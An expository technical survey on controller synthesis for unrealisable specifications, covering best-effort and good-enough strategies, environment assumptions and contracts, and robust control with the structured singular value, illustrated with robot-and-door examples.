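The usual definition of a good strategy doesn't cover states from which the agent cannot force a win. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, objected that this treats all strategies in those states as equivalent, although some may well succeed. The real environment may be random or even cooperative. Even a hostile environment may lack some of the moves that the model allows.

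Faella prefers a standard from game theory. Strategy σ₁ dominates strategy σ₂ if σ₁ succeeds in every environment where σ₂ succeeds and in at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) calls such a strategy best-effort. Waiting in the lobby forever is not admissible, because driving forward at every step dominates it. Waiting succeeds in no environment, while driving forward succeeds in any environment where the person eventually opens the door to a robot that keeps driving forward.

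Checking a strategy against all others in all environments would be hopeless, but there is an equivalent test that looks at one history at a time. Aminof and colleagues give each history one of three values:

- It is winning if the agent can still force success.
- It is pending if the agent cannot force success but some environment would allow it.
- It is losing if success is no longer possible.

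A strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the value of every history it can reach. It forces success where it can, and elsewhere it avoids needlessly making success impossible. In the lobby every history is pending, so the robot must never give up. If the person opens the door and the model specifies that it will stay open, the history becomes winning and the robot has to go through.

Faella had proved this equivalence for games without assumptions about the environment. The more surprising half is that no rival can dominate a strategy σ that passes the test. If a rival succeeds in some environment where σ fails, the two strategies must at some point make different moves there. At the first such point, the agent could not have forced success, or σ would have succeeded. Some continuation by the environment therefore defeats the rival after its move. But success was still possible,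 so some other continuation lets σ succeed after its move. Consequently, there is an environment that behaves as before up to that point, then defeats the agent after the rival's move and lets it succeed after σ's. The rival fails in this environment and σ succeeds, so the rival does not dominate σ.

Unlike winning strategies, best-effort strategies always exist for LTL goals, which are either met or not. Dietmar Berwanger proved this more generally in 2007, for games with any number of players. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) shows that his result does not extend to all games with numerical payoffs. For example, suppose a robot earns one unit for each step it waits before pressing a button, and nothing if it never presses it. Every strategy that presses the button is dominated by one that waits a step longer, and never pressing it is also dominated, so no best-effort strategy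 exists.

The algorithm for finding a best-effort strategy solves two games on the same automaton. It first computes the winning region and a winning strategy for it, as ordinary synthesis does. It then solves the game with a cooperative environment, which only requires searching for a path to the goal. The final strategy follows the winning strategy inside the winning region and the cooperative plan everywhere else. In the door example, the winning region contains only the mailroom and the cooperative plan in the lobby is to drive forward, so the robot keeps driving forward until it gets through. For Brenguier's sender, an admissible strategy is to retransmit each packet until the acknowledgement arrives.

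Aminof and colleagues proved that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis, even when the designer adds assumptions about the environment. A direct translation into a more general logic had suggested a bound two exponentials higher. Worst-case complexity is therefore no reason to settle for the answer "unrealisable" instead of asking for a best-effort strategy. If a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy wins, so the designer loses no guarantee by asking for best effort.

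### Good-enough strategies

Best effort is a weak standard in that it permits long delays. A robot that waits in the lobby for a thousand steps before driving forward is also making a best effort, because success remains possible throughout. Driving forward from the first step does not dominate this strategy, because the comparison covers every environment, including one where a person opens the door only to robots that have waited a thousand steps.

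*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) compares strategies on input sequences instead. It calls an input sequence hopeful if some output sequence can be paired with it to satisfy the specification. A good-enough strategy satisfies the specification on every hopeful sequence. In the door example, a sequence is hopeful if the door is open at some step. The robot that drives forward at every step gets through on all of these sequences. The robot that waits a thousand steps is not good enough, because it fails if the door is open only at the first step.

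This standard is close to that of Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner, who looked for a dominant strategy, one at least as good as every other. The two standards agree on input sequences. For any hopeful sequence, some strategy succeeds by producing the right outputs regardless of the inputs, so a dominant strategy must succeed on that sequence too. According to the survey *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), an algorithm can find a dominant strategy for a system with a single controller, or prove that none exists, in doubly exponential time.

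A good-enough strategy may not exist, because it must succeed without knowing the rest of the sequence. Suppose the lobby has two doors, and the robot must commit to one before the person unlocks either the left or the right. Both "left" and "right" are hopeful, since the robot could get through in either case by choosing the matching door. No strategy chooses correctly in both cases, so none is good enough, but choosing either door is a best-effort strategy.

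Good-enough synthesis also ignores the agent's influence on its inputs. If a robot annoys the person so much that the door stays shut permanently, the resulting input sequence is not hopeful, so the robot has met the standard. This matters a good deal when the inputs come from people who react to the robot, but little when they are weather readings.

When the specification is an LTL formula, the doubly exponential translation into an automaton again accounts for most of the computation. Synthesis takes much less computation if the designer supplies a deterministic parity automaton, a machine that reads infinite sequences and has a number, called a priority, assigned to each state. The problem is then exactly as hard as deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton can make its choices from the past alone. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) shows that this takes polynomial time for any fixed number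 of priorities, and polynomial space in general. On infinite runs, good-enough synthesis also reduces to ordinary synthesis for the formula "if some outputs would satisfy φ, then φ". *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) notes that writing the condition into the specification may make it exponentially larger, and *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) proves that the reduction fails for tasks that end.

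### People with goals and people with little memory

The person at the door probably has a goal other than stopping the robot. Brenguier and colleagues use such goals in assume-admissible synthesis, which applies dominance to the environment as well as the agent. The designer states a goal for each side and looks for an admissible agent strategy that succeeds against every admissible environment strategy. Suppose the person has to carry boxes through the door again and again. Keeping it shut forever would defeat the person's own goal, so it is not admissible. Every admissible strategy eventually opens the door, so a robot that drives forward at every step is certain to get through. Deciding whether the agent has such a strategy takes polynomial space for the games that Brenguier and colleagues consider.

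The guarantee depends on the stated goal being correct, and designers often don't know what the people around a robot are trying to do. Raju and colleagues therefore assume nothing about the human's goal and instead limit how complicated the human's behaviour can be. They model the human as a machine with at most k memory states, an approach that Orna Kupferman and others had proposed earlier. The workspace has three charging stations. To block all three, the human needs four states, one for each lane and one to return to the starting position. A human with three states can block at most two stations, so one is always free.

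The robot can learn which three-state human it faces by elimination. It assumes the human is a particular three-state machine and acts in a way that would succeed against that machine. If the human does something the machine would not do, the robot rules that machine out and tries the next. There are finitely many such machines, so the robot eventually recharges. In classical synthesis this learning is useless, because an unrestricted environment's past behaviour does not restrict what it may do next.

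Learning this way is safe only if the robot can recover from every experiment. Raju and colleagues call a game k-transducer live if the agent can still eventually succeed after every history that some k-state environment could have produced. Deciding whether a game has this property is co-NP-complete in the size of the environment's machine, which is still hard, but SAT solvers can often handle such problems. Without the property, synthesis is PSPACE-hard, because the algorithm also has to work out which experiments are safe.

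Raju, Ehlers and Topcu (2020), in *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory*, studied environments that cannot see the agent's internal state. Even if such an environment also has no memory, deciding whether the agent can guarantee success is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether the environment can guarantee the agent's failure is only NP-complete. In some games neither side has a winning strategy, which cannot happen in ordinary synthesis, where both sides see everything.

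Limiting memory doesn't solve the door problem. A person who always keeps the door shut needs only one state, so even the tightest limit allows this behaviour and the task remains unrealisable. The method excludes elaborate obstruction, such as following a robot from lane to lane, but not simple obstruction, which can be just as effective. The designer also has to choose k, and in the charging example the guarantee disappears when k goes from three to four.

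### Settling for some of the objectives

A specification is often a list of objectives, only some of which are unachievable. Cao and colleagues propose to achieve as much of the list as possible, and they distinguish two meanings of "as much as possible". Suppose a robot has five equally valuable goals, one for visiting each of Rooms 1 to 5. One path leads to Room 1. The other has a switch, which the environment controls, that determines whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

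| Robot's first choice | Rooms it can promise by name | Rooms it is sure to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Path to Room 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path with the switch | 0 | 2 |

Max-guarantee synthesis looks for the most valuable set of objectives that one strategy can promise in advance, so it sends the robot to Room 1. Max-observation synthesis adds up the value of the objectives that each run actually satisfies, and picks the strategy whose worst run has the highest total:

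V(σ) = min over input sequences x of Σ V(φ), summed over the objectives φ that the run of σ on x satisfies.

It sends the robot towards the switch. The appropriate meaning depends on the use. If people in Room 1 are waiting for a delivery at an agreed time, it matters that the promise names that room, whereas a cleaning robot may as well clean whichever two rooms it can get into.

A third version, incremental max-observation, recalculates after every history what the robot can ensure. Suppose the switch has let the robot into Room 2, and from there it can go either to Room 3 or to both Rooms 4 and 5. Plain max-observation ranks these options equally, because the total in the worst run from the start is two rooms either way. Under the incremental version, the robot goes to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three rooms.

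These methods take little more computation than ordinary synthesis. Max-guarantee and max-observation synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete. Cao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,145 unrealisable specifications from an annual synthesis competition, for which ordinary synthesis would have returned no strategy. Each had between 2 and 50 objectives. With a limit of 300 seconds on a laptop, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 of them, and the three algorithms for the observation versions solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation synthesis ensured a higher value than max-guarantee synthesis in only 16 cases, so the difference illustrated by the five-room robot was rare on these benchmarks. The observation versions also have to keep track of many more combinations of objectives. If the robot must satisfy any 16 of 20 objectives, there are 4,845 ways to choose them.

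These methods still plan for the worst case, but with fewer objectives. If the door robot's only objective is to reach the mailroom, it can't guarantee success, so standing still is as good as driving forward under all three versions, and none of them gives the robot a reason to try the door.

De Giacomo and colleagues combine a partial guarantee with best effort. The designer lists increasingly demanding objectives, for example "clean room A", then "clean room A and deliver package B". At every point, the strategy guarantees as many of these as it can and keeps as many of the others as possible within reach. If a helpful move by the environment makes it possible to guarantee the delivery, the strategy then guarantees that too. Such a strategy always exists, and the extra computation grows only with the square of the number of objectives. However, the designer must be able to arrange the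 objectives so that each includes the one before it.

### When best effort is a bad gamble

Dominance compares strategies by the environments in which they succeed, ignoring how likely those environments are. Suppose a robot has time to try only one of two entrances. People open the front door for nine robots in ten, while the side entrance is across a busy road, where nine robots in ten are hit by a car. In some environments the front door stays shut and the road is clear, and in others the reverse is true, so neither choice dominates the other and both are best-effort. A synthesis tool may therefore return the strategy that crosses the road. Faella gives a similar abstract example in which all of the agent's strategies are admissible, but only one gives the best chance of success against a random opponent, which is one half.

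Aminof and colleagues accept this limit. They note that their method cannot rank two strategies that succeed in different environments, because it uses only a logical specification, without probabilities or utilities. An assumption that excludes one of the environments would justify choosing one strategy over the other, but only if the assumption were true.

An alternative is to model the environment as random and maximise the probability of success. Faella considered an opponent that picks each move with equal probability, but rejected it as a general standard for reasons the door example can illustrate. If the lobby has both an unblockable corridor and a door that opens at random half the time, a robot that keeps trying either one reaches the mailroom with probability 1. Maximising the probability of success therefore gives no reason to prefer the corridor, although only the corridor is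 guaranteed to work. It can also give no reason to keep trying. Suppose the robot has to pass through the door infinitely many times, and after each passage there is an even chance that someone locks it for good. The probability of success is then zero whatever the robot does, so parking it counts as optimal, although a robot that kept trying would succeed if the person never locked the door. Faella suggested that some applications might combine the two standards, with a strategy that forces success wherever it can and maximises the probability of success elsewhere.

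This combination would choose the front door over the road, but it still treats all failures alike. Suppose there is no front door, and the robot must decide immediately whether to cross the road or stay put forever. The specification is "never be wrecked, and eventually deliver". Staying put avoids a wreck but fails the specification in every environment, because the robot never delivers. Crossing satisfies the specification if the cars stop, so it dominates staying. Every best-effort strategy therefore crosses, even if only one robot in a hundred survives. Maximising the probability of success also favours crossing, because one chance in a hundred is better than none.

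The designer can prevent this by using the tiers of De Giacomo and colleagues, with "never be wrecked" as the first objective and "never be wrecked, and eventually deliver" as the second. The robot can guarantee the first by staying put, so it doesn't cross. But it would also stay put if 99 robots in 100 got across safely. If a delivery is worth 10, a wreck −20 and staying put 0, crossing is better when the chance of arriving is above two thirds. Neither method takes that chance into account, so the best-effort robot crosses even when it is far below two thirds, and the tiered robot stays put even when it is far above.

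## Adding assumptions about the environment, and how they fail

The robot in the lobby could guarantee its delivery if the designer made an assumption about the person at the door. Suppose the designer weakens the requirement so that the robot must reach the mailroom if the person opens the door infinitely often. A robot that drives forward at every step meets this specification.

Computer scientists call this the assume-guarantee form:

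A → G.

Here A is an assumption about the environment and G is the guarantee the system must provide. The arrow is ordinary logical implication, so a run satisfies the formula if G holds or A fails. If the person stops opening the door, anything the robot does counts as correct.

### Computing a missing assumption

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann's 2008 method computes a missing assumption from the unrealisable specification. The assumption must be sufficient, meaning some strategy satisfies A → G. It should also be weak, so the proof covers as many environments as possible.

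An example from hardware design shows how hard it is to find a good one. A unit receives requests and cancellations and sends grants. Every request must eventually lead to a grant, but the unit may not send a grant in the step after a cancellation or another grant. No system can do this if the environment cancels at every step. Chatterjee and colleagues compare several assumptions:

- "The environment never cancels" is sufficient, but a system built on it would ignore the cancel signal.
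- "The environment refrains from cancelling infinitely often" is also sufficient, but it demands pauses even when no request is waiting.
- "After each request, there is eventually a later step without a cancellation" is sufficient and demands less.

The third assumption needs the word "later". If the pause could fall in the same step as the request, the environment could pause for that step only and then cancel forever. Sending the grant immediately would not solve this, because a second request can arrive together with that grant, and the unit may not send two grants in a row.

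There may also be no single weakest assumption. In the lobby with two doors, the robot must commit to one door before the person unlocks either. Assuming that the person will unlock the left door is enough, and so is assuming that they will unlock the right door. The weaker assumption that they will unlock one of the two is not enough, because the robot doesn't know which to choose.

The method works on the game graph in two steps:

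1. Find all states from which the system and the environment could still succeed by cooperating, and forbid every environment move that leaves this set.
2. Select some of the remaining environment moves and require fairness for them. If play reaches the state where such a move is available infinitely often, the environment must make the move infinitely often.

In the single-door example, the first step forbids nothing, because success always remains possible. If the person could also brick up the doorway, the first step would forbid that. The second step requires that if the attempts to drive through never end, the person does not block them all.

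The first step takes polynomial time in the size of the graph. In the second step, finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so Chatterjee and colleagues instead look for a set from which no move can be dropped. Their algorithm starts with fairness conditions on all environment moves and removes them one at a time as long as the rest are still sufficient. To test a set, it replaces the fair choices with random ones, because a random choice repeated forever takes every option infinitely often with probability 1. Each test takes quadratic time if the goal is to visit certain states infinitely often.

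Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the first step yields the unique smallest set of forbidden moves that does not restrict the system. Brenguier objects to counting moves and compares assumptions by the behaviours they allow. By that measure, more than one assumption can be optimal, and there may even be infinitely many optimal assumptions. Brenguier suggests letting the designer choose among them by supplying a scenario, an example of behaviour that the finished system must allow.

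Brenguier also proved that, among the assumptions an environment can ensure, the optimal ones correspond to admissible strategies, the best-effort strategies described earlier. So a designer who asks for best effort in effect accepts such an assumption without stating it.

### Mining assumptions from counterstrategies

Engineers have to read an assumption before they can judge whether it is true, and the 2008 method may produce an automaton that no temporal-logic formula describes. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, generate short formulas instead. They work in GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of temporal logic whose central formula is

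(A₁, …, Aₘ each hold infinitely often) → (G₁, …, Gₙ each hold infinitely often).

Designers can add conditions on the initial state and on single steps. Synthesis takes polynomial time for GR(1) but doubly exponential time for full temporal logic.

If a specification is unrealisable, the algorithm computes a counterstrategy, as in Raman and Kress-Gazit's game, and looks for simple formulas that hold on all of the counterstrategy's runs. The negation of any such formula is a candidate assumption, because it rules out that counterstrategy. If the specification is still unrealisable with the candidate added, the algorithm repeats the process with a new counterstrategy.

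In one example, a unit similar to the one above must also issue a valid grant infinitely often, and no grant is valid while a "clear" signal is on. The first counterstrategy keeps both the request and the clear signal on permanently. Assuming that the request signal is off infinitely often rules this out, but a second counterstrategy still keeps the clear signal on. The algorithm then finds several sets of assumptions that make the specification realisable. Two of them imply that the clear signal is never on, which a designer who included the signal probably did not intend. A third restricts the clear signal only around steps without a request. The counterstrategies contain no information about which of these sets the real hardware will satisfy, so a person has to check.

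The loop can also accumulate assumptions it doesn't need. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) describes almost the same example, where the search first adds "the clear signal is off infinitely often" and then "whenever the data are invalid, the clear signal is off in the next step". The second assumption is sufficient by itself, but a search that only adds assumptions never tries it alone. The paper's algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption rules out and deletes an assumption if the others already rule out all of the recorded counterstrategies. On standard benchmarks, this consistently produced shorter solutions.

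### Satisfying the formula by breaking the assumption

Suppose the robot has a third move in the lobby, leaning on the door to hold it shut whatever the person does. A robot that leans forever never reaches the mailroom. But it also makes the assumption "the door opens infinitely often" false, so it satisfies A → G, and a synthesis tool may return it as a correct solution. The 2014 survey *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, by Roderick Bloem and others, compares this to a football coach who promises a win provided no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

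The survey's formal example is a system that must grant every request in the next step. It may assume that requests arrive infinitely often and that no request follows another before a grant. If the system never grants anything, then after its first request the environment must either make another before a grant, which violates the second assumption, or stop making requests, which violates the first. The system satisfies the formula in both cases.

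GR(1) synthesis prevents this by using a stricter form of the implication. Under this form, the system may break a safety guarantee only once the environment has broken a safety assumption. "Grant in the next step" is a safety guarantee, so a system that withholds the first grant violates it before the environment has violated any of its assumptions.

This repair fails if the guarantee is only that a grant eventually follows each request. There is then no step at which the system has definitely violated the guarantee, so it can withhold grants until the environment violates the assumption. The stricter reading also doesn't exclude the leaning robot, because the assumption that the door opens infinitely often and the guarantee that the robot eventually reaches the mailroom are both liveness properties.

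The survey lists four goals for a synthesised system:

- **Be correct.** Provide the guarantees if the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy.** Provide them as well as possible even if the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up.** If the guarantees are out of reach in the worst case, try to provide them anyway.
- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

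Ordinary implication meets only the first. The survey's example of laziness is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If more planes arrive, the assumption is false, and a system that stops serving every plane still satisfies its specification. The survey also gives different ways to score the four possible outcomes, and the following table applies them to the door. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

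| Outcome | Ordinary implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door stops opening, robot never arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Door keeps opening, robot never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Door stops opening, robot arrives | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Door keeps opening, robot arrives | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under ordinary implication, leaning on the door is as good as delivering the parcel. The error-resilient scores rank delivery higher, but they still rank the leaning robot above one that stands idle beside a working door. Only the cooperative scores rank the idle robot above the leaning one. None of the eleven approaches that the survey compared met all four goals.

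### Assumptions that the environment can keep

One remedy is to accept an assumption only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the system does. Chatterjee and colleagues impose this requirement, which rules out "the door opens infinitely often" because a person cannot open a door that a robot is holding shut. The fairness condition their method computes for the door meets the requirement. Under this condition, the person has to let the robot in only if the robot keeps driving forward. A robot that leans on the door to hold it shut doesn't make the condition false, so it still has to deliver the parcel.

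*Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, builds the same idea into the definition of an assumption, which it treats as a non-empty set of environment strategies. A set of runs qualifies only if each run can arise from an environment strategy that keeps every possible run inside the set. This condition matters because the environment has to act without knowing what the robot will do later. For example, a run with no ringing and a shut door satisfies the assumption "if the robot ever rings the bell, the door is open at every step". But a person who intends to keep this promise has to hold the door open from the start, in case the robot rings later. The robot can therefore ignore the run with the shut door when it plans. The paper gives an algorithm that removes all such runs from an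 assumption written in temporal logic.

The survey calls the condition rather strong, and some useful assumptions don't meet it. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's and must keep the total force steady. This is possible only if we assume that the pilot's inputs are well behaved, but those inputs depend partly on the forces the stabiliser applies. A stabiliser could therefore satisfy the specification by provoking the pilot into erratic movements that violate the assumption.

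Their solution keeps the assumption and adds requirements on how the system treats it. For example, a designer can require that every point in every run has some continuation in which the assumption holds. Bloem and colleagues combine such requirements on A, G and A → G into 128 specifications, of which only 15 differ in meaning. Their algorithm finds the most cooperative level the system can enforce and moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour later allows it. It has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis.

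A computer repair firm illustrates the levels. It promises to deliver a new computer after every breakdown, or to repair the old one and add free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way to the customer eventually clears. A firm that blocks the road itself and does nothing else satisfies A → G. A firm that sends a technician with the supplies and leaves the road clear also satisfies it, and the assumption can still come true. A third firm blocks the road but keeps delivering new computers, so it keeps its promise whether or not the blockades clear, but makes the assumption impossible. The hierarchy ranks the last two firms above the first but doesn't rank them against each other. The designer has to decide whether the customer's computer matters more than other people's use of the road.

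### Contracts between components

When the environment is another component of the same design, its designers can take on the assumption as a requirement. Engineers write such agreements as contracts, pairs (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A component fulfils the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule for combining two contracts, after adding to each G all behaviours outside its A:

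G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside G).

The combined system has to keep both promises, and its assumption covers only what the components don't provide for each other.

Carelessly written contracts can let both sides fail. Suppose the building's door has a motor, and the building's contract guarantees that the door opens infinitely often, assuming the robot never leans on it. The robot's contract guarantees that it never leans on the door and that it delivers the parcel, assuming the door opens infinitely often. The combined guarantee allows runs where everything works, but also runs where the robot leans on the door and the door stays shut, because each side's failure excuses the other's. The remedy is for the robot's contract to guarantee unconditionally that it will not lean on the door, so that only the delivery depends on the door opening. The rule then gives a combined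 contract that guarantees delivery and assumes nothing about the outside world.

Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger's assume-guarantee synthesis, as *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes it, avoids the problem by constructing both components together. The two programs must jointly satisfy both specifications, and each must also keep working with any replacement for the other that meets the same specification as the program it replaces. Suppose one component sends pulses at irregular intervals and the other must repeat each pulse one step later. A repeater that pulses at every third step works with one sender, but only a repeater that reads the incoming signal works with every sender. Brenguier objects that the method assumes a rational environment whose objective is known. This assumption is reasonable for two programs from the same company, but less so for a program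 and a passer-by.

A contract can also demand too much of the other component. Suppose a delivery robot needs a cleaning robot to stop using the lift eventually. "The cleaner eventually moves to the basement for good" would be sufficient, but it makes the cleaner's own task impossible if that task is on the ground floor. "The cleaner eventually stops using the lift" leaves this possibility open. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, call an assumption permissive if it excludes no run in which the original specification holds. They build such assumptions from three templates:

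- The environment never makes a certain move.
- The environment makes a certain move only finitely often.
- If play keeps returning to the states where a group of moves is available, the environment makes at least one move from the group infinitely often.

For a parity game with n states, their algorithm takes time at most proportional to n⁴. It avoids the NP-hard problem in the 2008 method because it doesn't look for the smallest assumption. The assumption it finds is also sufficient, and the environment can satisfy it, so a second synthesis tool can use it as a requirement for the other component.

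### When an assumption fails during use

Even a well-chosen assumption may fail occasionally. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu developed a version of k-resilience for GR(1). A k-resilient system still provides its guarantees if the environment breaks its safety assumptions up to k times between periods of good behaviour that are long enough for the system to recover. If the assumption is that the door opens at least once every ten minutes, a 2-resilient robot copes with two missed deadlines before the next such period. When tolerating more failures of one kind means tolerating fewer of another, the method shows the designer all the best compromises. The method can't count violations of liveness assumptions, such as "the door opens infinitely often".

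Another approach is to call a human. Wenchao Li and others proposed this for systems such as autopilots, according to the same survey. Their controller compares the environment's behaviour with a counterstrategy and alerts the human at least a set number of steps before a possible failure. As long as the environment departs from the counterstrategy, the controller continues alone, even though the specification is unrealisable. The house-patrolling robot from the earlier example would ask for help only if people and fires kept appearing in time with its movements. The approach requires someone available to take over within the warning time.

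Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, let the system learn which assumptions hold. Their example is a cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, assuming every door opens infinitely often. If one door stays shut permanently, an ordinary GR(1) strategy no longer has to make the robot clean, so the robot may stop. Under such a strategy, the robot may also park beside a door and block it. Krishna and colleagues instead compute a separate strategy for each subset of doors that might keep opening, and none of these strategies prevents the environment from satisfying all the assumptions. Ten doors require 1,024 strategies.

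While the robot works, a monitor for each door estimates the likelihood that the door will keep opening. The robot chooses among its strategies at random, favouring those that fit the estimates. The estimates are never certain, but they converge to the truth if the gaps between openings have a fixed upper limit, even an unknown one. Krishna and colleagues proved that the robot's choices then converge to the strategy that cleans the most rooms. In their tests, convergence took at most a few hundred steps, and their tool finished on benchmarks where a method without learning ran out of time.

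The proof also assumes that the robot's behavior doesn't affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot doesn't block them. This assumption fails if a resident starts locking the bedroom because the robot comes in too often. The proof also guarantees convergence only in the long run, so it doesn't limit how many rooms the robot misses while it is learning.

### Who has to make the assumption true

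An assumption makes a useful guarantee possible, but someone else then has to ensure that the assumption holds. Developers can prove an assumption about their own program, and a technician can test and maintain a door motor. An assumption about the public is harder to secure, because the person at the door never agreed to open it. A designer who assumes that nobody will ever press "cancel" gets a working proof, but the first user who presses the button finds that nothing happens.

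If a strategy provably satisfies A → G, then G holds in every run where A holds, so

P(G) ≥ P(A).

The proof therefore justifies no more confidence in the guarantee than people have in the assumption. Suppose a proof relies on 20 assumptions, each of which fails in one run out of 100. If they all fail in different runs, the proof covers only 80 percent of runs. Weaker assumptions hold more often, so a proof that relies on them covers more runs.

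The designer must estimate P(A) with the system running, since the system may affect whether the assumption holds. If a door opened every day before the robot arrived, that record is poor evidence once the robot leans on the door and keeps it shut. P(A) is then zero, and the inequality is still true but guarantees nothing.

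## Robust control and the choice of uncertainty set

In control engineering, an assumption about the environment is usually a range of numbers. An engineer designing a delivery robot may not know how heavy the load will be or how steep the street is, but can assume that both stay within certain limits. The values within these limits form the uncertainty set, and robust control is the search for one controller that works for all of them. A larger set covers more of what can happen but lowers the controller's performance, and if the set is too large, no single controller works for all of it.

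### Feedback and the small-gain condition

A feedback controller measures how far a system is from where it should be and uses the measurement to correct it. Consider a two-wheeled delivery robot that has to stay upright. Let y be its tilt and u the correction from its motor. In a very simple model, the tilt changes at the rate

dy/dt = py + qu.

Here p is the rate at which a tilt grows by itself (or shrinks, if p is negative), and q is the strength with which the motor acts. If the controller applies the correction u = −Ky, where K is a constant called the gain, the equation becomes dy/dt = (p − Kq)y. Its solution is

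y(t) = y(0) · exp((p − Kq)t).

If p < Kq, the loop is stable, meaning that every tilt dies out. If p > Kq, even the smallest tilt grows until the robot falls over. With p = 4, q = 2 and K = 3, the loop is stable because 4 is less than 6. But if a weak battery halves q, Kq falls to 3 and the robot falls over. To make the controller robust, an engineer therefore has to choose K for a whole set of values of p and q.

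Larger systems have many signals, and engineers separate the part they know from the part they don't. M stands for the modelled system together with its controller, and Δ, the perturbation, for the difference between the model and the real machine. Signals leave M, pass through Δ and return to M, so the two form a loop. In 1966 George Zames proved that if M and Δ are each stable, the loop is stable whenever

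(gain of M) × (gain of Δ) < 1.

The gain of a system here is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Suppose M has a gain of at most 10 and Δ has a gain of at most 0.09. A disturbance then shrinks to at most 0.9 of its original size after one trip around the loop, to at most 0.81 after two, and eventually dies out. This happens whenever the product of the two gains is below 1, which is the small-gain condition. To apply it, an engineer needs to know only how large the perturbation Δ can be.

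If the perturbation can take any form, the condition is also exact, because once the product can reach 1, some perturbation destabilises the loop. In most machines, however, engineers know more about the perturbation than its size. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives two examples. They may know that separate perturbations enter at different points in the system, or that the phase of a perturbation, which determines how its effects line up in time with the original signal, stays within certain limits.

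### Perturbations with a known structure

Suppose an error in a robot's speed control disturbs its steering with a tenfold amplification, but an error in the steering doesn't affect the speed at all. With steering as the first channel and speed as the second, the system is

M = [[0, 10], [0, 0]].

This matrix has a gain of 10, so the small-gain condition guarantees stability only for perturbations smaller than 0.1. That limit is correct if the perturbation can be any 2-by-2 matrix, because the perturbation could then feed a tenth of the steering signal into the speed control. The signal would return from speed to steering at ten times that size, so it would never die out.

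But suppose the steering motor and the speed motor are separate devices, and each one's error depends only on its own signal. The perturbation is then diagonal, with entries δ₁ and δ₂ and zeros elsewhere. A disturbance can pass from speed to steering, but nothing carries it back. The loop loses stability only if the determinant of I − MΔ is zero, and here

det(I − MΔ) = 1

for every δ₁ and δ₂. Errors a thousand times larger than the small-gain limit would still not destabilise this loop. An engineer who relied on the small-gain condition might buy expensive motors or slow the robot down to prevent a failure that cannot happen. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call the condition "far from necessary" for perturbations with this kind of structure.

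John Doyle introduced the structured singular value, written μ, in 1982 to measure what such a system can withstand. It has the central role in Doyle's *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (1985), a review that covers both unknown components and uncertain physical parameters. The engineer first states which perturbations are possible, for example all diagonal ones. As Packard and Doyle (1993) define it in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*,

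μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest possible Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

and μ(M) is 0 if no possible Δ makes the determinant zero. For the robot, μ is 10 if any matrix is possible and 0 if only diagonal ones are.

Accounting for the structure of the uncertainty doesn't always make the analysis less cautious. *Essentials of Robust Control* (2000), a set of lecture slides, gives the matrix [[−1/2, 1/2], [−1/2, 1/2]], which has a gain of 1. The diagonal perturbation with δ₁ = −1 and δ₂ = 1 destabilises it, so μ is also 1 and the small-gain condition is not too cautious in this example. The engineer has to calculate μ to find out whether structure helps.

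Testing one perturbation at a time leads to the opposite mistake. The same slides describe a system with two control loops, where a number a measures how strongly they affect each other. If only one loop is perturbed, the system tolerates any error below 1, whatever the value of a. If both are perturbed in opposite directions, errors of

1/√(1 + a²)

are enough to destabilise it. With a = 10 this is about 0.1, so a system that passes both separate tests with errors of 90 percent can fail when both loops are off by 10 percent. Engineers still learn to make these comparisons: NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025), a workshop lecture, works through loop-at-a-time margins, multi-loop margins and unstructured uncertainty for the same system.

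Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard in general, but engineers can often get a good upper bound by changing the units in which they measure each channel. If they measure the robot's steering in units 100 times larger, the 10 in M becomes 0.1, and the small-gain condition allows perturbations of up to 10. The new units don't change δ₁ and δ₂, since each relates a channel to itself. Still larger units give still larger limits, which confirms that no diagonal perturbation destabilises the loop. Changing units doesn't help when the perturbation can be an arbitrary matrix, because it enlarges the matrix's entry that carries steering errors into the speed control.

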